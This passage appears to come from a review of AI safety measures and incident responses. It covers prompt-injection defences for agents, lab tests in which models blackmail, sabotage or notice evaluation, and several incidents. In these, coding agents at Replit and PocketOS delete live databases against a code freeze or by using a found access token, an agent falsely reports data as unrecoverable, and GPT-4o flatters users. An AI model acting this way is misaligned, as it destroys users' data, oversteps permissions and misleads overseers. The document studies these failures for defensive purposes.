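The filtered models did much worse on questions related to biological threats and about as well on everything else the researchers tested. Circuit breaking gave similar protection in ordinary use, but filtering held up better when the researchers tried to train the knowledge back in. Further training usually undoes earlier safeguards within a few hundred steps, where each step is one small update to the model. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens (word fragments) of relevant scientific text, and harmless further training didn't weaken their protection.

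This is strong evidence for removing a hazard at its source, at least when the hazard is knowledge. But the filtered models could still answer questions about a relevant passage when the researchers put it in the prompt, so filtering is less useful for an agent that can search the web. Circuit breaking blocked this use of supplied text, so the two methods complemented each other.

O'Brien and colleagues also tested whether teaching the models false information about the topic would add protection. This training gave no convincing benefit over filtering, and it often improved the models' scores on the dangerous questions. Even false documents may have taught the models to recognize the kind of answer that tends to be correct on a multiple-choice test. On the original test, choosing the longest answer gets 46% right, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers removed the questions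 that models could answer from the choices alone, but the test still measures knowledge related to a threat, not whether someone could carry it out.

### Restricting what an agent can do

CaMeL, a 2025 design from Google DeepMind, protects agents against prompt injection by limiting the influence of untrusted text. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) explains that CaMeL divides the work between two models. A planning model writes a program that specifies which tools to use and in what order. A separate model reads emails, web pages and other outside material but cannot change the plan. A malicious email might still give the agent a false fact, but it cannot add a step such as forwarding the user's files.

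Restricting what an agent can do works well on AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated office and banking tasks. *AgentArmor* (2025) reports that attacks succeeded 0% of the time against CaMeL and 2% against Progent, which checks each use of a tool against a policy that allows only what the task needs. Defenses that relied on prompts did not keep the rate as low. AgentArmor's own system, also restrictive, let through slightly more attacks than Progent and completed 72% of tasks, compared with 73% for an unprotected agent. Its developers ran the comparison and had an interest in the result, but it shows that restricting an agent need not make it much less useful.

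Restrictions can make agents slower and increase the number of tokens they use. *ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL significantly slower than defenses based on prompts or filters, because the programs it writes are longer than an ordinary choice of tool. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapted the idea to agents that operate a computer through its screen. Its CaMeL version used 1.88 times as many tokens as an unprotected agent, and 6.57 times as many with an extra layer of checks. A version built on a rival design, Fides, used 29.6 times as many because it called the planner again at every step.

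*INFUSE* (2026) is the main evidence against assuming that a restrictive design will always beat retraining. It tested two such designs and a retrained model, Meta-SecAlign, on the same kind of failure. Only the retrained model measurably improved security. A simplified version of CaMeL left the success rate of attacks about the same, while Progent cut usefulness by 64–75% on three of the four models with data. An agent that had completed 80 of 100 tasks would then complete only 20 to 29.

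The two sets of results probably differ because the agents had different tools. AgentDojo gives an agent narrow tools, such as one for sending a payment, so it is easy to write a policy for when each is allowed. *INFUSE* applied its restrictions to the command line, where a single tool can read, change or delete almost anything. A policy for such a tool tends to be either too loose to help or too strict to work with. *INFUSE* also limits its conclusions to its own adaptations, which do not include the full version of CaMeL.

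### From the laboratory to real use

A falling failure rate in a laboratory can have causes other than a better model. Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, studied scenarios like the blackmail test, in which a model must either do harm or lose a goal. They split the usual measure into two parts:

harmful action rate = share of runs that reach a decision × share of those decisions that are harmful

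A model's harmful action rate depends on how often it reaches a decision about whether to do harm and how often it then chooses harm. Suppose one model reaches the decision in every run and chooses harm 10% of the time, while another reaches it in one run in eight and then chooses harm 80% of the time. Both have a harmful action rate of 10%, but the second would be far more dangerous in a job that regularly presented it with the choice. When Jaipersaud and Creager had Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct work through a simulated mailbox, its low rate came mostly from runs that never reached a decision, not from refusals. A fix that made the model read fewer emails could lower the rate without making it less likely to choose harm when it did reach a decision.

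Small changes to the scenario also affect the results. The same model did more harm when it had to answer by using a tool instead of writing text, and less when it had to discover the conflict for itself. Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much better in a sabotage scenario when the AI in it was called Claude than when it had another name. A developer can compare two fixes within one scenario, but shouldn't expect the same rates of harmful behavior when customers use the model.

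Models may also recognize that they are being tested. In 12 of its 20 runs of the sabotage scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that it might be in an evaluation. It sabotaged the project in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight, but the difference is too small to tell whether the suspicion affected its behavior. A model that never fails in 20 runs could still have a true failure rate of up to about 14%.

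In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) found that tests with a fixed list of attacks often overstate protection. They also found that against attackers who adapt, most defenses either fail or sacrifice considerable usefulness, though some restrictive designs still help.

Researchers can answer some of these questions by testing fixes on real traffic. Cunningham and colleagues ran their final filter on queries to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month, so their refusal rate is more trustworthy than most. They could not measure how many dangerous answers the filter prevented, because nobody knows how many people would have asked for them or used them.

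## What developers changed after AI incidents

Outside the laboratory, most information about AI fixes comes from news reports. *When AI Fails, What Works?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) gathered 9,705 articles from three public databases of AI incidents and found some response in about 6,900 of them.

GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, extracted the responses from each article and suggested ways to group them. The researchers compared its groups with the 23 types of measure in *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* and added nine that were missing, including feature restrictions, court action, compensation and denial of responsibility. The model then gave each article up to five labels, for a total of 23,994, or about 3.5 per article.

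The nine new types received 9,629 of the labels (40%). The original list came from 13 published frameworks, so advice on managing AI risk seems to leave out much of what happens after an incident. The number of types grew by 39%, from 23 to 32. Popchanovska and colleagues report a 67% expansion because they divide the number of labels in the new types by the 14,365 in the original types.

The labels don't rank fixes by strength. "System and feature restrictions", for example, covers both taking a model offline, which works whatever anyone does afterward, and promising not to use AI for a certain task, which works only if someone keeps the promise. Not all the responses are fixes. From one article about disturbing videos on YouTube Kids, the model extracted nine "mitigations", including an apology and a statement that YouTube acts quickly when it finds such videos. Many responses also come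 from people other than the developer. A Texas lawyer who filed fake citations written by AI had to pay $2,000 and take a course on generative AI, but this didn't change the software that generated them.

The researchers checked 300 of the labeled texts by hand and revised their instructions to the model until they were satisfied, but they report no error rate. They found that different instructions changed each category's share of the labels by only 1–3%. This shows the model was consistent, but it could have made the same mistakes each time.

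News coverage also distorts the count. Journalists are likely to report a lawsuit or a suspended product but may never hear that a developer rewrote a prompt. An incident that several outlets cover can count several times. The totals are therefore better evidence of which responses become public than of which fixes developers use most.

Popchanovska and colleagues report that Air Canada suspended its chatbot completely after a dispute that cost it about US$482 in refunds, plus legal costs. Suspension is the strongest fix available for a chatbot, and the airline chose it after a very small direct loss.

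### The flattering update to ChatGPT

OpenAI released a faulty update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, on April 24 and 25, 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI patched the system prompt late that Sunday and on Monday began rolling back the update, which took a day.

The patch therefore gave users some relief a day or two before the rollback was complete. Even one day mattered, because 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. It is unclear how much the patch helped, because OpenAI published no measurements of flattery before and after it, and the rollback soon replaced the patched model.

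OpenAI's explanation changed within days. After the first fix, OpenAI employee Aidan McLaughlin wrote that the update had launched with a system message that had unintended effects, and that the company had "found an antidote". The programmer Simon Willison quoted the post on April 29. By May 2, OpenAI was attributing the problem to how it had trained the model. Among other things, it suspected a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers. A team that trusted the first explanation might have stopped at the patch. A rollback is useful here because it can work before anyone has found the cause.

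Before the release, some expert testers had said that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway because users in a small trial liked it. OpenAI later promised to change how it approves new models by adding tests for flattery, letting volunteers try some models early, and treating problems with personality, reliability or deception as reasons to block a launch.

Most of these would count as new procedures on the VA's list. A launch test could act as a forcing function if a failure automatically stopped the release, but OpenAI's commitment also covers "qualitative signals", which people have to interpret. In April, OpenAI's staff received such a signal and overruled it.

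### Goblins

The clearest example of a fault returning after a fix, and one of the least harmful, is the tendency of OpenAI's models to keep mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains the cause. The use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the company launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming at first, but it investigated again when GPT-5.4 produced a larger increase.

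The investigators found that the habit was concentrated in "Nerdy", an optional personality that users could select. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblins. By those figures, a Nerdy response contained about 78 times as many goblins, on average, as any other response:

(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

OpenAI then compared answers the model had given to the same tasks during training. In 76.2% of the datasets checked, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style had given higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins. OpenAI had applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but these mentions grew at nearly the same relative pace without the prompt. OpenAI thinks the habit spread partly because the company reused the model's own answers as training material.

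In March 2026, OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, and goblins became less common in GPT-5.4's responses. OpenAI also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. These changes addressed the cause, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found it. Goblins appeared more often in GPT-5.5's responses than in GPT-5.4's, although GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality.

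OpenAI therefore added an instruction to the prompt for Codex, its programming tool. According to Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’*, the instruction also bans talk of gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. The patch was a stopgap, because the better fix came too late for this model. Codex users can easily remove the instruction with a command that OpenAI published. Letting the model talk about goblins again is harmless, but a developer could not rely on a patch like this to prevent dangerous behavior in a tool whose users can edit its instructions.

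Retiring Nerdy dealt with only part of the problem, although removing a feature is normally one of the strongest fixes. By the time OpenAI retired it, the habit was already in the model's weights and in the data for the next model. OpenAI published its explanation in April, too early to show whether models trained entirely after the cleanup still had the habit.

### Grok's changing instructions

In February 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, stopped naming Musk and Donald Trump as leading sources of misinformation. xAI attributed this to a prompt change by an employee who had previously worked at OpenAI, and removed the change. But in tests in April, Grok still didn't repeat its earlier criticism, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). The Decoder suspects that xAI was also influencing the answers in some other way.

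On May 14, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, including one about a picture of a dog. xAI said someone had changed the prompt without authorization at about 3:15 that morning, bypassing its review process. It restored the old prompt and announced further measures within about two days. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduces the statement, which said xAI would publish Grok's prompts so that outsiders could comment on changes, add checks to stop employees from altering the prompt without review, and set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

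The statement doesn't give enough detail to judge the strength of the second measure. Software that blocks the installation of unreviewed prompts would be a forcing function, but a rule telling employees to get a review would be weaker, and someone had already ignored xAI's existing review process. Publishing the prompts and monitoring the answers both rely on people noticing a problem after it starts.

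On July 7, 54 days after the May incident, an update to Grok's software brought back old instructions. Grok posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot on X, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). xAI had announced the monitoring team to speed up its response to this kind of failure.

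Whether the July incident counts as a recurrence of the May one depends on how broadly one defines the incident. In both cases, unwanted instructions reached Grok and it produced extremist material. But an employee's edit caused the first and a software update caused the second, so the checks on employees' edits adopted in May would not necessarily have caught the July fault. Publishing the prompt, also a May measure, wouldn't have helped either if the old instructions came from elsewhere in the code.

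xAI went further in July. It took Grok offline, deleted the outdated code and said that it had rebuilt the entire system to prevent more abuse. Deleting the code is the strongest of these steps, because no later update can load instructions that no longer exist.

The incident still affected Grok 4, a newer model. When users asked for its surname, it searched the web and found jokes about "MechaHitler". When they asked for its opinion, it sometimes looked up what Musk had said. On July 15, xAI said it had changed the prompts to mitigate both problems. Willison (2025) traced the new wording, in which xAI told Grok to answer from its own analysis and not to trust outside sources about its identity. xAI later added "even when asked" to the second instruction, presumably because the first version did not cover every case.

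xAI also said that it intended to correct the searches for Musk's views in the model itself, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*. Outsiders would have had difficulty checking. In *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views*, The Decoder noted that the company had not released system cards, the documents in which developers describe a model's training and test results.

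In a later xAI incident, users discovered that the company's command-line programming tool could upload the whole folder they ran it in to xAI's servers. One user reported that it had uploaded passwords, private keys and family photos. xAI disabled the feature about a day after the complaints began, and Musk promised to delete everything the tool had uploaded. Willison had seen no official explanation of why the tool did this. Disabling the feature prevents further uploads without anyone having to remember anything, but users have to trust that xAI deleted the files.

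### Agents that deleted databases

Replit lets people build software by describing what they want. In July 2025, its programming agent deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses. Lemkin had declared a "code freeze", meaning the agent should change nothing. After deleting the data, the agent wrongly told him that he couldn't recover it. The app was a demonstration, but Lemkin lost about 100 hours of work, according to heise online's *Vibe coding service Replit deletes production database*.

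Replit had been using the same database for previews, testing and the live app, so the live data was safe from the agent only as long as the agent followed Lemkin's instruction. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced on July 20 that the company had started separating development databases from live ones "to prevent this categorically", rather than relying on a more forceful instruction, according to SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025). Fortune (2025) also lists better recovery tools and a planning mode in which users can discuss changes without the agent touching their code. Masad promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation, according to NDTV (2025).

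Lemkin called the changes "mega improvements". *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding*, a review by his company SaaStr, adds that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation about backups, which helps explain why it falsely claimed the data was gone. A user who believes a deletion is permanent may start rebuilding by hand when a backup is available.

The separation limits the agent's permissions. According to Replit's *Development and production*, the agent can't modify the live database and reads only a copy of it. Data can still be lost. When a user publishes an app, Replit applies the agent's changes to the structure of the live database, which can include deleting a table. Replit first flags changes that could remove data and asks the user to approve them, so the protection depends on how carefully the user reads the warning. The separation also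 doesn't cover databases from other companies, which an app can use.

The fix also took much longer to reach everyone than the announcement suggested. In Replit's older system, copying an app also copied its database connection, so both apps and their published versions used the same database. Replit shut down these shared databases on June 8, 2026, almost 11 months after Masad's post. In terms of the pump example, the new lock was effective, but its coverage was incomplete for most of a year.

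A similar deletion happened on April 24, 2026, at PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses and kept its data with Railway, a cloud provider. An agent in the programming tool Cursor, reportedly running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a test version of the software when it deleted the live database and its backups, according to AI Incident Database's *Railway API*. On Railway's blog, Abdelwahab explains that the agent had found a long-lived access token, a kind of password for programs, on a developer's machine. It used the token to send a delete command directly to Railway's programming interface.

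A person who deleted the same data through Railway's website would have had 48 hours to undo the deletion, but the programming interface deleted it immediately. Abdelwahab says this was because automated scripts had always relied on commands taking effect immediately.

Railway already knew about this difference. Another customer had lost data through the same command around April 13, though it is unclear whether an AI agent was involved. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, an employee replied that the documentation warned of permanent deletion and that the 48-hour window applied only to the website. Like a hospital's reminder to staff about an existing policy, this reply left the hazard in place.

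After the PocketOS incident, Railway recovered the data within about three days and extended the 48-hour window to its programming interface. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026), dated May 1, says the company made the change after seeing the agent's deletion, to keep a runaway script or an overeager agent from wiping out data with one command. The change took only about a week, so difficulty was probably not the reason the earlier case had gone unfixed.

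The window makes an agent's deletion reversible if someone notices in time, but it doesn't prevent the deletion. PocketOS lost its data on a Friday, so under the new rule its chance to undo the deletion would have ended on Sunday. Tokens with narrower permissions could have blocked the command. Railway said it was reconsidering how it grants those permissions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). At the time, Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic about their part in the incident.

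### Speed and strength

The table rates a fix as stronger the less it relies on people or a model behaving correctly. The ratings come from applying the VA's reasoning to the developers' descriptions of their fixes, not from the developers themselves.

| Incident | First fix | Later fixes | Strength | Afterward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o flattery, April 2025 | Prompt patch, about three days after release began | Rollback begun the next day; new launch tests and rules | Weaker, then stronger, then mostly procedural | No published measurements |
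| Grok and South Africa, May 2025 | Old prompt restored | Published prompts, review checks and monitoring, announced within about two days | Rollback of the prompt, then mostly weaker | Unwanted instructions returned after 54 days by another route |
| Grok's antisemitic posts, July 2025 | Chatbot disabled on X after 16 hours | Old code deleted, system rebuilt | Stronger | Jokes about the incident misled Grok 4 |
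| Grok 4's searches, July 2025 | Prompt patch | Wording extended; model-level correction planned | Weaker | The first wording needed an addition |
| Replit deletion, July 2025 | Separate databases, started within days | Last shared databases shut down in June 2026 | Stronger | Some routes to data loss remain |
| Goblins, 2025–2026 | Nerdy personality retired, about four months after the first signs | Reward removed and data filtered; prompt patch for GPT-5.5 | Stronger, then weaker | Returned in GPT-5.5 |
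| PocketOS deletion, April 2026 | Data restored within about three days | 48-hour undo within about a week; token permissions under review | Stronger against permanent loss | Deletion itself still possible |
| xAI's programming tool | Upload feature disabled in about a day | Promise to delete the data; code published | Stronger, then dependent on the company | Cause not explained |

Several of the strong fixes were fast. xAI switched off a feature in about a day, Replit began separating databases within days, and Railway changed its interface in about a week. The AI companies owned the systems they changed and needed no new equipment, so they avoided two of the obstacles that hospital teams describe.

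Strong fixes were harder to make for unwanted behavior than for unwanted actions. Railway could add a delay to one command without knowing why the agent had sent it, but OpenAI had to change ChatGPT's prompt or replace the model.

Developers gave few reasons for choosing quick fixes. OpenAI patched ChatGPT's prompt to reduce the harm quickly. It patched Codex because GPT-5.5 had started training before the company understood the cause. xAI said only that it had changed Grok 4's prompts to mitigate the problems and would make further adjustments as needed. Neither company mentioned cost or a lack of authority, which are reasons hospital investigators often cite. But a company has little reason to tell angry customers that a better fix was too expensive, so the omission is weak evidence that cost played no part.

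### Problems with judging fixes from cases

None of these cases has a comparison group. OpenAI changed the prompt for ChatGPT's users and replaced the model a day later, so nobody can separate the effects of the two fixes. Developers could often create a comparison group by giving a patch to half of their users for a few hours, much as OpenAI had tested the faulty update on a small share of users before releasing it to everyone. The other half would continue to receive the faulty version, which may be acceptable for a fault like the goblins but not for a chatbot that encourages impulsive decisions.

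Published causes are also scarce, and most come from the company responsible. OpenAI's goblin investigation is unusually detailed and uses figures to identify a particular reward. xAI blamed an unauthorized change in May but, as VentureBeat noted, did not name anyone or explain how the change got past its review. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), which examined more than 750 incidents, concludes that some uncertainty about causes, harm and severity is unavoidable. Without a known cause, readers can tell how much a fix depends on good behavior but not whether it addresses the right problem.

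Recurrence is hard to measure because developers replace models so often. OpenAI went from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5 in about six months. Suppose a serious fault appears once every six months on average, and a developer replaces the model four months after fixing the fault. Even if the fix did nothing, there would be about a 51% chance of no recurrence in those four months (e^(−4/6) ≈ 0.51). That chance would fall to 5% only after about 18 months, and by then the developer would have replaced the model several times.

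Frequent faults are easier to track from one model to the next, if they can be counted. OpenAI could track how often its models mentioned goblins because a computer can search billions of words for "goblin". To track flattery, it would have to judge whether each compliment was deserved.
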